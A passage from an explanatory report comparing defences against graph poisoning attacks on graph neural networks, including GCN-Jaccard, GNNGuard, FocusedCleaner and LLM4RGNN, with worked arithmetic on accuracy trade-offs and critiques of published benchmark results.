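| After deleting 2 genuine edges instead | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Each correct deletion makes the remaining inserted edges easier to find. One mistake makes genuine and inserted edges score the same, and a second reverses the ranking, so further rounds would delete the last genuine edge before any inserted one. Rescoring therefore increases the effect of the first few decisions, whether they are right or wrong. A defender who deletes in rounds should start with the clearest cases, and might have a person review the first few.

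### Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

GCN-Jaccard is the standard example of a method that deletes edges once, before training. It comes from *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, the 2019 paper whose target node had gained several neighbours with no features in common. The method computes the Jaccard similarity between the features of each edge's two nodes, deletes the edges that score below a threshold, and trains an ordinary graph convolutional network on the remaining graph. It needs node features, so Zhu and colleagues couldn't test it on Polblogs, a network of links between political blogs that lacks them.

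In Zhu and colleagues' 2022 tests on Cora, with a 10% Metattack budget, GCN-Jaccard raised robust accuracy from 61.4% to 68.2%. Sirohi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Graph Neural Networks through p-Laplacian*, report 75.2% for the same method, attack, budget and dataset. Sirohi and colleagues describe training on 80% of the nodes, while Zhu and colleagues trained on 10%, which probably accounts for much of the gap. A seven-point difference between two papers can therefore be very weak evidence about which defence is better.

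Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Structure against Adversarial Attacks on Graph Representation Learning*, first delete edges with very low feature similarity, then look for further edges that may join different classes. To find these, their method predicts each node's label from two different views of the graph and relies on the labels on which both views agree. They report that this makes graph convolutional networks more robust than several competing models. The second step can catch an inserted edge between two papers that share some vocabulary but belong to different subjects. However, it will also flag genuine citations between subjects, and its labels come from a graph that may still contain inserted edges.

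### GNNGuard: weighting messages by similarity

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGUARD*, moved the comparison inside the GNN. Their defence, GNNGuard, recalculates the weight of every edge at every layer, using the representations at that layer instead of only the original features. It starts with the cosine similarity s(u, v) of each pair of neighbours. If node u has n neighbours with non-zero similarity, the weights in its average are:

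weight of neighbour v = [s(u, v) / sum of u's similarities] × n / (n + 1)

weight of u itself = 1 / (n + 1)

Suppose the node with neighbours at 1, 1, 1 and −4 has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the first three and 0.2 to the last. The three genuine neighbours then get a weight of 0.24 each, the inserted one gets 0.08, and the node itself gets 0.20. The average rises from −0.2 to 0.4. If the last similarity were 0, the result would be the same as deleting the edge.

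The weights depend on how a neighbour compares with the node's other neighbours, so they don't help a node with only one neighbour. That neighbour gets a weight of 1/2 whatever its similarity, as in an ordinary average. The same edge can also have a different weight in each direction, because the comparison is made separately at each endpoint.

GNNGuard then combines the two directional weights using learned parameters and deletes the edge from that layer if the result falls below a chosen threshold. Because deleting many edges between layers can make training unstable, it also carries over part of each edge's weight from the layer before:

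final weight = β × previous layer's weight + (1 − β) × current weight

The coefficient β is between 0 and 1, and the GNN learns it during training. An edge that GNNGuard deletes at the second layer can therefore still have a small weight there.

In 2020, Zhang and Zitnik also measured how much each part of GNNGuard contributes. They attacked ogbn-arxiv, a large citation graph of computer science papers, using direct Nettack with a budget equal to the target's degree. Without a defence, a graph convolutional network classified 23.5% of the targets correctly. GNNGuard raised this to 35.0% without the deletion step, 40.5% without the carried-over weights, and 42.5% with both. Deletion also mattered more than the carried-over weights in the other four GNNs they tested. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which many edges inserted around one node keep much of their combined influence if they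 are only given low weights. There were only 40 targets per graph, so the two-point gain from the carried-over weights is weak evidence that they help.

In one example, Nettack added four fake citations between a networking paper and very different papers on artificial intelligence. A GNN trained on the poisoned graph classified the networking paper as artificial intelligence. With GNNGuard, the GNN again classified it as internet technology, with a confidence of 0.489, compared with 0.536 on the clean graph.

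Two papers tested GNNGuard on Cora against Metattack, with quite different results. These are the robust accuracies of a graph convolutional network with and without it:

| Attack budget | Zhang and Zitnik (2020): no defence | GNNGuard | Zhu and colleagues (2022): no defence | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 71.1% | 71.6% |
| 15% | 65.1% | 73.9% | 52.8% | 54.3% |
| 25% | 53.1% | 72.9% | 35.0% | 40.4% |

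At the largest budget, GNNGuard gains about 20 points in the first paper and 5 in the second. The attack was also more damaging in the second paper, where accuracy without a defence was 18 points lower than in the first. Zhang and Zitnik had a strong incentive to tune their own method carefully, while Zhu and colleagues were comparing it with theirs and may have relied on standard settings. The 5-point gain is probably closer to what a defender would get without much tuning, though neither paper tests that directly.

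Cosine similarity assumes homophily, but a defender can replace it with another measure. For graphs in which a node's class depends on its position, Zhang and Zitnik compared how often small patterns, such as triangles and stars, occur around each node. On artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes under direct Nettack attacks, this raised the robust accuracy of one GNN from 45.0% to 77.5%. The defender has to know in advance which kind of similarity matters.

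#### A newer weighting method

Sirohi and colleagues learn the weights before training the GNN instead of recalculating them at each layer. Their method, pLAPGNN, chooses a set of edge weights that minimises two costs. One grows as the weights move away from those in the suspect graph, and the other grows when heavily weighted edges join nodes with different features. If each edge could be treated separately, the best weight would have the form:

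w = max(0, 1 − c·d)

Here d is the sum of the differences between the two feature vectors, with each difference raised to the power p, and c sets how strongly the method penalises these differences. With c = 0.1, an edge with d = 2 keeps a weight of 0.8, one with d = 8 keeps 0.2, and one with d = 10 or more drops to 0. The method therefore down-weights doubtful edges and deletes the worst ones. In the full calculation, edges that share a node also affect one another's weights.

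The paper attributes much of the method's robustness to the choice of p. But Cora's features record only whether a word is present, so each difference is 0 or 1 and raising it to any power changes nothing. Unless the features are rescaled first, the choice of p can't explain the results on Cora. At a 5% Metattack budget there, pLAPGNN reached 80.8%, compared with 79.1% for GCN-Jaccard and 82.3% for ProGNN, an older method that learns a cleaned graph together with the GNN.

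### What a learned link predictor adds

GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard both rely on a fixed rule that similar nodes should be connected. GNNGuard compares representations learned by the GNN, but the GNN is trained to classify nodes, not to predict which pairs have edges.

A learned link predictor trains on the graph's edges, so it can learn that papers in one field regularly cite papers in another with a different vocabulary. It can also use evidence such as shared neighbours. This should protect some of the unusual but genuine edges that a similarity filter would delete. However, inserted edges become positive training examples, which is the circularity discussed earlier. GCN-Jaccard avoids this completely because it has no trained scorer. GNNGuard avoids it only partly because its representations come from a GNN trained on the poisoned graph.

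### FocusedCleaner: using flagged edges to narrow a search

FocusedCleaner, the system from Zhu and colleagues, uses a link predictor without letting it decide which edges to delete. It works in rounds:

1. Train a simplified two-layer GNN on the current graph.
2. Train a link predictor on the GNN's outputs and a compressed version of the node features, then score every edge.
3. Mark the nodes at both ends of each flagged edge as likely victims of the attack.
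4. Make a list of all the edges that touch a likely victim.
5. Estimate how reducing the weight of each edge on this list would change the classification error after retraining, and delete the edge with the most favourable estimate.
6. Return to step 1, and stop after deleting 10% of the graph's edges.

An edge with a high score can therefore still be deleted if one of its nodes also has a suspicious edge. The system depends less on accurate edge scores as a result, because the link predictor only has to find the right part of the graph.

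The error in step 5 combines two measurements, one based on the known labels of validation nodes and the other on the predicted labels of test nodes. At first only the known labels count, because the predictions are unreliable while most of the inserted edges are still present. The predicted labels count for more as cleaning proceeds, and halfway through, the two measurements have equal weight. A further term penalises graphs in which connected nodes have very different features.

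The table shows the robust accuracy that Zhu and colleagues reported in 2022 for Cora under Metattack. They trained the same kind of graph convolutional network on every cleaned graph and averaged ten runs, so the columns are comparable. GASOLINE is the rewiring method from the first section, restricted here to deletions.

| Attack budget | No defence | GCN-Jaccard | Mask-GVAE | GASOLINE, deletions only | FocusedCleaner with link predictor |
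|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71.1% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 79.4% | 81.0% |
| 10% | 61.4% | 68.2% | 63.0% | 74.1% | 79.3% |
| 15% | 52.8% | 60.5% | 57.2% | 66.2% | 76.5% |
| 20% | 42.8% | 54.3% | 50.2% | 58.2% | 71.1% |
| 25% | 35.0% | 47.5% | 43.7% | 51.5% | 66.0% |

The nearest newer figure is from Sirohi and colleagues, who reported over 76% for pLAPGNN at the 25% budget in 2026, but they used far more training nodes.

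After the 5% attack, FocusedCleaner raised classification accuracy by ten points even though about two-thirds of the edges it deleted were genuine. It deleted about 532 edges, and its overlap score implies that around 177 of them were insertions. Accuracy probably rose because FocusedCleaner chose edges by their effect on classification, so many of the genuine edges it removed may have joined nodes of different classes and been of little use to the GNN. This is acceptable if the defender only wants good predictions, but not if the aim is to recover the original citation graph.

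The link predictor's contribution is harder to isolate. FocusedCleaner beats the restricted GASOLINE by 5 points at the 10% budget, but it also differs in its error measure and its penalty for dissimilar neighbours. Zhu and colleagues also built a version without a link predictor, which finds victims by how much a node's predicted class differs from those of its neighbours. It reached 81.1% at the same budget, slightly above the 79.3% in the table. Narrowing the search therefore seems to help, but it doesn't require a link predictor.

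FocusedCleaner can also fail when it uses the link predictor. Zhu and colleagues tested it against a second graph-wide attack, MinMax, which treats edges as continuous quantities during its search and then samples a set of changes. On Cora, with a 25% budget, FocusedCleaner with the link predictor raised accuracy from 58.6% to 77.4%. On Polblogs, which has no node features, it raised accuracy only from 62.6% to 67.0% at a 15% budget, while the version without a link predictor reached 90.3%. The link predictor version did better on Polblogs against Metattack, raising accuracy from 71.9% to 83.4% at a 10% budget. A defender whose graph has no node features should probably not rely on this predictor alone.

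Cleaning also helps GNNs designed to resist attacks. On Cora with a 10% Metattack, one such model, ElasticGNN, scored 67.1% on the poisoned graph and 80.7% after FocusedCleaner had cleaned it. An ordinary graph convolutional network scored 79.3% on a graph cleaned the same way, so most of the benefit came from the cleaning.

The main drawback is repeated training. Deleting 532 edges takes 532 rounds, and each round trains a new GNN and a new link predictor. GCN-Jaccard needs only one comparison per edge. The method suits a graph the size of Cora much better than one with millions of edges.

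### Rebuilding the graph with an autoencoder

A graph autoencoder, the kind of model behind AANE, has to reconstruct the edges from one short vector per node. The vectors don't have room to record every edge separately, so the model tends to reproduce regular patterns and miss isolated exceptions. A defender can therefore keep the edges that the model reconstructs well and drop the others. In principle, the defender can also add edges between nodes that are unconnected in the suspect graph but that the model gives a high probability of being linked.

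Mask-GVAE, a 2021 method, combines this with clustering. According to Zhu and colleagues, it alternates between dividing the graph into groups with few edges between them and training a variational autoencoder, which draws each node's vector at random from a learned distribution. The groups guide the autoencoder, and the method removes the edges that don't fit.

Zhu and colleagues allowed Mask-GVAE only to delete edges, so their results don't measure a full reconstruction. On Cora under Metattack, it raised accuracy by 2 to 9 points compared with no defence. Its results against MinMax were erratic. On Polblogs, it lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 70.9% at a 10% attack budget but raised it from 52.8% to 69.2% at 25%. Clustering can mistake a genuine bridge between groups for an inserted edge, as the block model did in the eight-node example. A defender can't tell in advance whether clustering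 will help or harm.

### Adding edges that the predictor expects

Deleting edges can't restore the ones an attacker removed. If two papers share several neighbours and much of their vocabulary, a link predictor may give them a high score even after an attacker has deleted the citation between them, so the defender can add it back. New edges can also replace genuine ones that the defender deleted by mistake, or connect a node that has very few edges left to more neighbours.

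Adding edges can correct a prediction even if the defender finds none of the edges the attacker inserted. In the example with neighbours at 1, 1, 1 and −4, connecting the node to three more members of its own class raises the average from −0.2 to (6 − 4)/8, or 0.25.

Adding predicted edges risks compounding the attack, because the attacker's edges affect the predictions. In the eight-node graph, A and E are in different groups and have no edge between them. Before the attack, they had one common neighbour, D. The inserted edge A–H gives them a second, H. A and B, which are in the same group, also have two. Because of this one inserted edge, a defender who connected every pair with two common neighbours would add the edges A–E and D–H.

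The large number of unlinked pairs makes this worse, as it does in ordinary link prediction. On Cora, wrongly accepting one pair in a thousand would add about 3,700 false edges. Many would do little harm in node classification, because an edge between two papers of the same class usually supports the right prediction even if neither cites the other. A false edge between classes does the same damage as an attacker's insertion. All the false edges are errors in a task that depends on the citations themselves.

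RS-GNN, which also down-weights doubtful edges, limits the danger by adding edges only between nodes with similar features. In the example, it would not add the edge A–E if the two papers had no words in common.

### LLM4RGNN: asking a language model about each edge

In *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the text of the papers instead. Their system, LLM4RGNN, uses a language model to rate the existing edges and a much smaller model to propose missing ones.

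To create training data for the first model, they attacked a clean citation graph with Metattack, Nettack and MinMax, so they knew which edges had been inserted. For each of 26,518 edges, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the texts at the two ends and asked for a short analysis and a relevance rating from 1 (irrelevant) to 6 (directly relevant). They discarded answers that contradicted what they knew about the edge, such as a rating of 5 for an inserted one, and used the rest to train Mistral-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters.

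On a new graph, the trained model rates every edge, and the system deletes those rated at or below a threshold. A threshold of 4 gave the best results. The second model learns from these ratings. It uses numerical summaries of two papers' text to estimate whether they should have an edge between them. The system then adds a limited number of the highest-scoring missing edges for each node.

This avoids much of the circularity in training a link predictor. The language model learns to recognize insertions from a different graph, where the inserted edges are known. It also reads only the two texts, so inserted edges can't raise their own ratings or one another's. The second model, however, learns from ratings on the suspect graph, so any insertion that the language model rates highly becomes a positive example.

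In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested the two steps separately on graphs poisoned by Metattack with a 20% budget:

| Graph | Insertions before | Insertions left | Accuracy after deleting | Accuracy after deleting and adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,053 | 102 | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Citeseer | 845 | 92 | 71.1% | 74.1% |

Adding edges gained roughly three more points on both graphs. On Cora, repairing the attacker's deletions can't be the main reason, because the 1,053 insertions account for almost the entire 20% budget. The new edges must have replaced genuine edges lost in the cleaning or given nodes more neighbours of their own class.

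The number of inserted edges left in the graph doesn't fully explain accuracy either. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rate the edges on Cora, 186 insertions remained and accuracy after deletion was 73.6%. With a trained version of Llama2-7B, an open model, 156 remained and accuracy was 78.8%. Thirty extra insertions are unlikely to lower accuracy by five points, so using GPT-3.5 probably also removed many more useful genuine edges.

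On Cora, the system added 9,878 edges after the 20% attack, nearly twice as many as the original graph had. On PubMed, a citation graph of medical papers with about 44,000 edges, it found only 57% of the insertions, leaving nearly 3,800 in place, but added about 97,000 new edges. Its robust accuracy there was still 85.0%, about a point below its result without an attack. The new edges seem to have outweighed the remaining insertions. These accuracies are therefore good evidence for replacing much of a graph with edges based on text, but weaker evidence that the system can identify an attacker's changes.

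The largest improvement was on a subset of ogbn-arxiv, where the robust accuracy of a graph convolutional network under a 20% Metattack budget rose from 34.0% to 69.2%. The system found 96% of the inserted edges there, compared with 57% on PubMed, probably in part because the training data came from a similar collection of papers.

LLM4RGNN was also tested against DICE, which deletes edges within classes and inserts edges between them. The training data contained no examples of this attack. When DICE had a 40% budget on Cora, LLM4RGNN raised accuracy from 71.6% to 79.5%. Roughly half of DICE's changes on that graph were deletions, so this is a better test of repair than Metattack, although the figure doesn't separate the effect of added edges from that of deletions. LLM4RGNN also raised accuracy on Cora from 55.1% to 84.1% against Nettack, which made five changes at each target. All the targets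 had more than ten edges.

The language model took about half a second per edge on Cora. Asking GPT-4 about every possible pair in PubMed would have cost about $9.7 million, so the system uses the small second model to search for missing edges. On the complete ogbn-arxiv graph, which has more than a million edges, the whole process took about seven hours on average. There, the language model rated edges in parallel, and the search covered only the 2,000 most similar candidates for each node.

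### GNNs that already use language-model features

Language models can also supply the node features, so that a GNN receives a vector summarising a paper's meaning instead of a list of its words. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that such features reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Under Metattack with a 20% budget on Cora and PubMed, accuracy fell by 23.1% on average, compared with 35.5% for an ordinary graph convolutional network.

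In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested 24 combinations of features and GNNs and also found them more robust than a GNN with simple word-based features. They then proposed an updated version of GCN-Jaccard that computes the cosine similarity of the language-model vectors at the two ends of each edge and deletes the edge if the similarity falls below a threshold. The method deletes edges once and does not use a trained link predictor.

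They tested it on a graph convolutional network after a high-budget Metattack. TAPE features come from a language model that first writes an explanation of each paper, while E5-Large converts the original text directly into a vector.

| Graph | TAPE: attacked | TAPE: filtered | E5-Large: attacked | E5-Large: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78.0% | 77.9% | 80.6% | 81.7% |
| PubMed | 84.9% | 94.2% | 84.7% | 94.0% |
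| ogbn-products | 84.3% | 86.3% | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 71.3% | 74.9% | 70.0% | 73.1% |

The filter helped in seven of the eight cases and raised accuracy by more than nine points on PubMed. On Cora with TAPE features it did almost nothing, although the attack had lowered accuracy by nearly four points. With TAPE features, the filtered PubMed graph gave better results than the unattacked graph. The filter must therefore have removed both inserted edges and genuine edges that were unhelpful for classification, much as FocusedCleaner appears to do.

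In all such results, the language model's training data may have included the test papers and even their subject labels. Ma and colleagues consider this likely for Cora and PubMed, so they also included Tape-arxiv23, a newer citation graph that many of the models predate. The filter gained more than three points there with both kinds of features, so its benefit doesn't seem to depend on memorised labels.

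Their comparison with older defences is less convincing. In their test, one of these defences, SimPGCN, lowered accuracy on Cora from 74.6% to 42.9%. When Zhu and colleagues ran it in 2022 after a 10% Metattack, accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 61.4% without a defence. The 32-point drop suggests a problem with the settings, so it probably isn't a fair measure of SimPGCN.

Choosing the threshold is also still a problem. Ma and colleagues found that the right value depends on the graph and is usually lower for graphs with more homophily. A defender can measure homophily only in the suspect graph, where the attacker's added edges have already reduced it. The defender may therefore set the threshold too high and delete more genuine edges than necessary.

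## Measuring what is lost when the graph was clean

A defender usually doesn't know whether anyone has attacked the graph. If nobody has, every flagged edge is genuine, and deleting it removes information without making the model safer. A defence that recovers many points of accuracy under attack can therefore be a bad choice for a graph that attackers rarely target.

### Genuine edges that score low

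Bridges between communities, such as D–E in the eight-node graph, are the clearest example. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo argue that such implausible true links may be functionally important.

Edges at low-degree nodes also score low, even when they are genuine. If a node has only one neighbour, the two have no neighbour in common, so the common-neighbour, Jaccard and Adamic–Adar scores of the edge between them are 0. If a node has two neighbours, both of its edges score 0 unless those neighbours are connected to each other.

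New or rare relations score low because a link predictor learns from existing edges. In an earlier example, the 10 genuine edges of a rare kind each scored 0.09. If the defender deletes all 10 and later retrains the predictor, the predictor will have no positive examples of that kind, and the next such edge will score close to 0. Repeated cleaning could therefore keep a new field of research from becoming visible in a citation graph.

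In a heterophilous graph, a score based on similarity flags the ordinary edges, because most connected nodes differ from each other.

Low feature similarity is fairly common even in Cora, where most citations join papers on the same subject. In *Exploiting Global Graph Homophily for Generalized Defense in Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that 548 of the 5,069 edges in the graph's largest connected part, about 11%, join papers with a Jaccard similarity below 0.01, which means they have almost no vocabulary in common. With that threshold, GCN-Jaccard would delete all 548 edges from a clean graph.

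Filtering beyond direct neighbours makes the problem much worse. Li and colleagues tried a filter that finds dissimilar papers two steps apart and deletes the weaker of the two edges connecting them. This can remove an edge between two quite similar papers. At three steps, the number of dissimilar pairs in Cora rises to 44,799, and they warn that separating them all could require deleting a substantial number of edges.

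### How a deletion cuts a node off

A graph convolutional network passes features, not labels, along its edges. Training adjusts the weights so that the features around labelled nodes lead to the right classes. An unlabelled node benefits if its neighbourhood contains features the model has learned to recognise, and deleting an edge can remove those features from the neighbourhood.

For example, suppose Y and two of its neighbours have the value 1, which is typical of the labelled members of class 1. A third neighbour of Y, called X, has the uninformative value 0. X has one other neighbour, Z, which also has the value 0 and has no other edges. If each layer averages a node with its neighbours, two layers give X a value of 0.36 and Z a value of 0.17, so the model places both in class 1.

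Deleting the edge X–Y reduces both values to 0, leaving the model with no evidence about X or Z. Z loses its evidence even though the deleted edge didn't touch it. X and Z are still connected to each other, so a defender who counted only nodes without edges would miss both.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test nodes have a single edge, the defence deletes this edge for 20 of them, and the model then misclassifies 10 of the 20. Average accuracy falls by only 1 point, but accuracy among the single-edge nodes falls by 20 points. If deletions elsewhere correct 10 other predictions, the average doesn't change.

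Low-degree nodes are also the easiest to attack. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* gives the share of attacked nodes that undefended GNNs misclassified, averaged over three strong attacks on the input of a trained model:

| Edges at the node | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The figures vary widely between runs for nodes with about ten or more edges, but the overall trend is clear. The paper suggests that defences should concentrate on protecting low-degree nodes. This is difficult for an edge filter because these nodes' genuine edges are among the most likely to score low, and each node has few edges to lose.

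### The four-way test

To measure both the benefit and the loss, a defender needs four accuracies: with and without the defence, on a clean graph and on an attacked copy. The test works as follows:

1. Start with a graph that there is good reason to trust, and create an attacked copy for each type and size of attack.
2. Train an ordinary GNN on the clean graph and on each attacked copy, tuning it as carefully as the defended model.
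3. Run the complete defence on the same graphs. This includes training the link predictor again, scoring the edges, choosing the threshold and removing the flagged edges.
4. Repeat everything with several random seeds, several divisions into training and test nodes, and several thresholds.
5. Report all four accuracies for each threshold, then report them again for groups of nodes with similar degrees. Use each node's degree in the original graph, since both the attack and the defence change it.

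Counting the nodes that lose all their edges also helps, as does deleting the same number of edges at random for comparison. If random deletion lowers clean accuracy as little as the defence does, the small drop may only mean that the GNN's accuracy doesn't depend on many of the graph's edges.

Test settings can matter as much as the choice of defence. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* used five random splits of each graph, with three runs on each split, and tuned every model on clean data. Compared with fixed settings, tuning changed the attacks' success rates by between −16 and +19 points, and the average size of the change was about 5 points. Including high-degree nodes among the targets lowered the success rates by almost 10 points on average, so a defence can look much better or worse depending on which nodes the test includes.

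### When the defence pays

The following accuracies are made up to show the calculation:

| Illustrative accuracy | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 82% | 81% |
| Attacked graph | 70% | 78% |

The defence costs 1 point when the graph is clean and gains 8 points when someone has attacked it. If the probability of an attack is p, the cost on a clean graph is c and the gain under attack is g, the expected change in accuracy is:

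p·g − (1 − p)·c

This is positive when p is greater than c / (c + g). In the example, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 8), or 1/9, so the defence helps on average only if the chance of an attack is above about 11%.

The break-even probability of poisoning is sensitive to small errors in the measured loss. If the true loss on a clean graph is between 0.5 and 1.5 points and the true gain on a poisoned one is between 6 and 10, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. A few seeds are often not enough to measure a half-point loss reliably.

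The break-even probability also depends on how much harm a wrong prediction does. If a mistake during an attack does five times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 8-point gain counts as 40 points, and the break-even probability falls to 1/41, or about 2.4%. Mistakes during an attack could easily be that harmful in fraud detection, where the attacker profits from them.

Here, p is the probability of an attack like the one in the test. If several kinds of attack are possible, the expected gain is the sum of each one's probability times the gain against it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a weak attack, against which the defence gains 2 points, and a 2% chance of a strong one, against which it gains 8. The expected gain is 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36 points. There is an 88% chance of no attack, in which case the defence loses 1 point, so the expected loss is 0.88 points. This is more than the expected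 gain, so the defence isn't worth using.

### A defence that costs as much as the attack

Published results lead to very different break-even probabilities. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (Wang, 2025) reports all four accuracies for a method that ranks the existing edges in Citeseer and deletes the most suspicious 20%. Link prediction can be used to prune edges in the same way, although this method isn't a link predictor.

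It first trains a GNN and builds a second graph that joins each node to the nodes with the most similar representations. It then compares this graph with the original and scores each edge between nodes p and q:

score(p, q) = sum over i of ζᵢ · (vᵢ(p) − vᵢ(q))²

Each vᵢ assigns a number to every node. The method chooses these numbers to differ a lot across edges in the original graph but only a little across edges in the second, and ζᵢ measures how strong this contrast is. An edge therefore gets a high score, and is more likely to be deleted, if its ends are neighbours in the original graph but far apart in the second.

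The attack adds edges between correctly classified test papers and similar-looking papers from other classes. Wang reports these accuracies for a two-layer graph convolutional network:

| Edges added by the attack | Full graph | Pruned graph | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 66.2% | – |
| 5% | 67.6% | 66.3% | never pays |
| 10% | 67.0% | 65.9% | never pays |
| About 15% | 66.2% | 66.3% | 96% |

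Pruning the clean graph lowers accuracy by 2.2 points, the same drop that the strongest attack causes in the undefended model. At the two smaller attack budgets, pruning the attacked graph also lowers accuracy. At the largest budget, pruning raises accuracy by 0.1 points, or one paper in the usual test set of 1,000. Pruning therefore raises expected accuracy only if the probability of an attack at that budget is above 2.2/(2.2 + 0.1), or about 96%.

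According to the abstract, the method can "significantly enhance the defense capability of GNNs in the high-perturbation regime". The evidence is that accuracy on the pruned graph changes by no more than 0.3 points under attack. But stable accuracy is useful only if it is also high, and accuracy on the pruned graph is about the same as the undefended model's under the strongest attack.

The order of the steps is a more serious problem. Wang pruned the clean graph first, then inserted the same edges into the full and pruned graphs, and didn't retrain either model. All of the roughly 910 deleted edges were therefore genuine, and the method couldn't have removed any inserted ones. The experiment measures what is lost by pruning a clean graph reasonably well, but it doesn't measure how well the method would clean a poisoned one. It also covers only one graph and one GNN, and each accuracy is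 the best test result from 200 passes through the training data, which probably makes all of them slightly too high.

### Defences with a better balance

Zhang and colleagues published clean and attacked accuracies in 2024 for both their own system, LLM4RGNN, and the older ProGNN. These are the results for a graph convolutional network on Cora:

| Defence | Attack and budget | Clean: without → with | Attacked: without → with | Break-even probability |
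|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGNN | Metattack, 20% | 84.25% → 80.85% | 57.41% → 76.07% | 15% |
| ProGNN | DICE, 40% | 84.25% → 80.85% | 71.62% → 71.76% | 96% |
| LLM4RGNN | Metattack, 20% | 84.25% → 84.13% | 57.41% → 81.41% | 0.5% |
| LLM4RGNN | DICE, 40% | 84.25% → 84.13% | 71.62% → 79.46% | 1.5% |

ProGNN loses 3.4 points on the clean graph. It could be a reasonable choice against Metattack, but it barely helps against DICE. A defender who had tested it only against Metattack would greatly overestimate its value.

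LLM4RGNN lowers accuracy by only 0.12 points, less than the variation between seeds, so the true loss on this graph could well be zero. However, the edges it adds may compensate for genuine ones it deletes, so a defence that only removes edges could lose more. The attack budgets are also large, and a smaller attack would leave less accuracy to recover, which would raise the break-even probability.

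### Heterophily and a misleading perfect score

In 2020, Zhang and Zitnik wrote that GNNGuard could defend any GNN without reducing its accuracy. They also wrote that it was the first defence to succeed on heterophilous graphs, where it compared nodes' structural roles instead of their features. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) shows how this can go wrong.

One of its heterophilous graphs, Chameleon, has 2,277 Wikipedia pages in five classes and 36,101 edges, which are links between the pages. GNNGuard deleted every edge. Its misclassification rate was then 0.00% against all seven attacks, at every budget. With a single edge change before training, the most effective attack made an undefended graph convolutional network misclassify 66.4% of its targets.

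The perfect score comes from how the test works. The test selects 50 nodes that the model classifies correctly before the attack and counts how many it misclassifies afterwards. Changing the graph can't affect the predictions of a model that doesn't use edges, so such a model would score 0.00% even if it had misclassified most of the other nodes from the start.

A made-up example shows why clean accuracy is needed as well. Suppose an undefended model classifies 60% of nodes correctly and attacks succeed against half of those, so its robust accuracy is 30%. A defended model that ignores the graph classifies 40% correctly with or without an attack. Its misclassification rate is 0% because attacks on the graph don't change its predictions. Compared with the undefended model, its accuracy is 20 points lower on a clean graph and 10 points higher under attack, so the defense improves expected accuracy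 only if the probability of an attack is above two-thirds.

The paper attributes GNNGuard's failure on Chameleon to heterophily, since similarity-based methods delete edges between dissimilar neighbours. This is probably only part of the explanation. Squirrel, the other Wikipedia graph in the tests, is also heterophilous, but attacks with a budget of one edge still succeeded against GNNGuard about 31% of the time, so GNNGuard must have kept some of Squirrel's edges. The paper reports exactly the same average, 31.36%, for attacks before and after training, which is unusual enough that it may be an error.

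The paper interprets the other defences inconsistently. The main text says that defences work better on heterophilous graphs because attacks succeed less often, but the appendix describes the same kind of change as a deterioration for GRAND, a defence that randomly hides node features during training. GRAND's misclassification rate fell from 19% on homophilous graphs to 3% on heterophilous ones. A lower rate means that fewer attacks succeeded, so it isn't evidence of deterioration, but it is evidence of a useful model only if clean accuracy stayed high. GCN-Jaccard has no results on these two graphs because of an implementation error.

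Before choosing a similarity filter, a defender can check for heterophily by measuring how often edges between labelled nodes join nodes of the same class. If a random 10% of nodes have labels, about 1% of edges have a label at both ends. That would be around 360 edges in Chameleon, enough for a reasonable estimate. In Cora it would be only about 50, enough to detect strong heterophily but not small differences. A low same-class share is a reason to use a block model or a bilinear decoder instead.

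### When deletion improves clean accuracy

Removing genuine edges can also make a model more accurate, because a real citation can be misleading evidence about a paper's subject. Suppose a model averages each node's value with those of its neighbours and predicts class 1 when the average is positive. A class 1 node with the value 0 and three genuine neighbours with the values 1, 1 and −3 has an average of −0.25, so the model misclassifies it. Deleting the edge to the third neighbour raises the average to 0.67 and corrects the prediction.

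In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 tests on PubMed, LLM4RGNN raised the clean accuracy of a graph convolutional network from 85.62% to 86.21%. The gain is small, but several times the variation between the ten seeds. Ma and colleagues' similarity filter also seems to have removed unhelpful genuine edges from PubMed.

If the cost on a clean graph is negative, the break-even formula isn't needed, because the defence is worth using whether or not anyone attacks. But the clean gain also changes how to interpret the gain under attack. Zhang and colleagues tested PubMed with insertions that their language model had rated as plausible:

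| Edges changed | Without LLM4RGNN | With LLM4RGNN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.62% | 86.21% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 84.23% | 84.70% | 0.47 |
| 10% | 81.51% | 84.82% | 3.31 |

At 5%, the system gains no more than it does on a clean graph, so the whole improvement could come from making the graph easier to classify in general. At 10%, it gains 3.3 points, about 2.7 more than on a clean graph, and this extra gain is better evidence that it protects against the attack.

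Clean accuracy can also rise when the deleted edges were genuine. A classifier may do better without citations between subjects, but a historian tracing how ideas spread between fields needs them. For uses like this, the defender should report the share of genuine edges that the defence keeps.

### Ways to limit the loss

The defender can change the scoring rule so that fewer useful edges score low. Talos, the method from Li and colleagues, looks beyond the features at an edge's two ends:

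score(u, v) = sum over all i and j of M(u, i) · J(i, j) · M(j, v)

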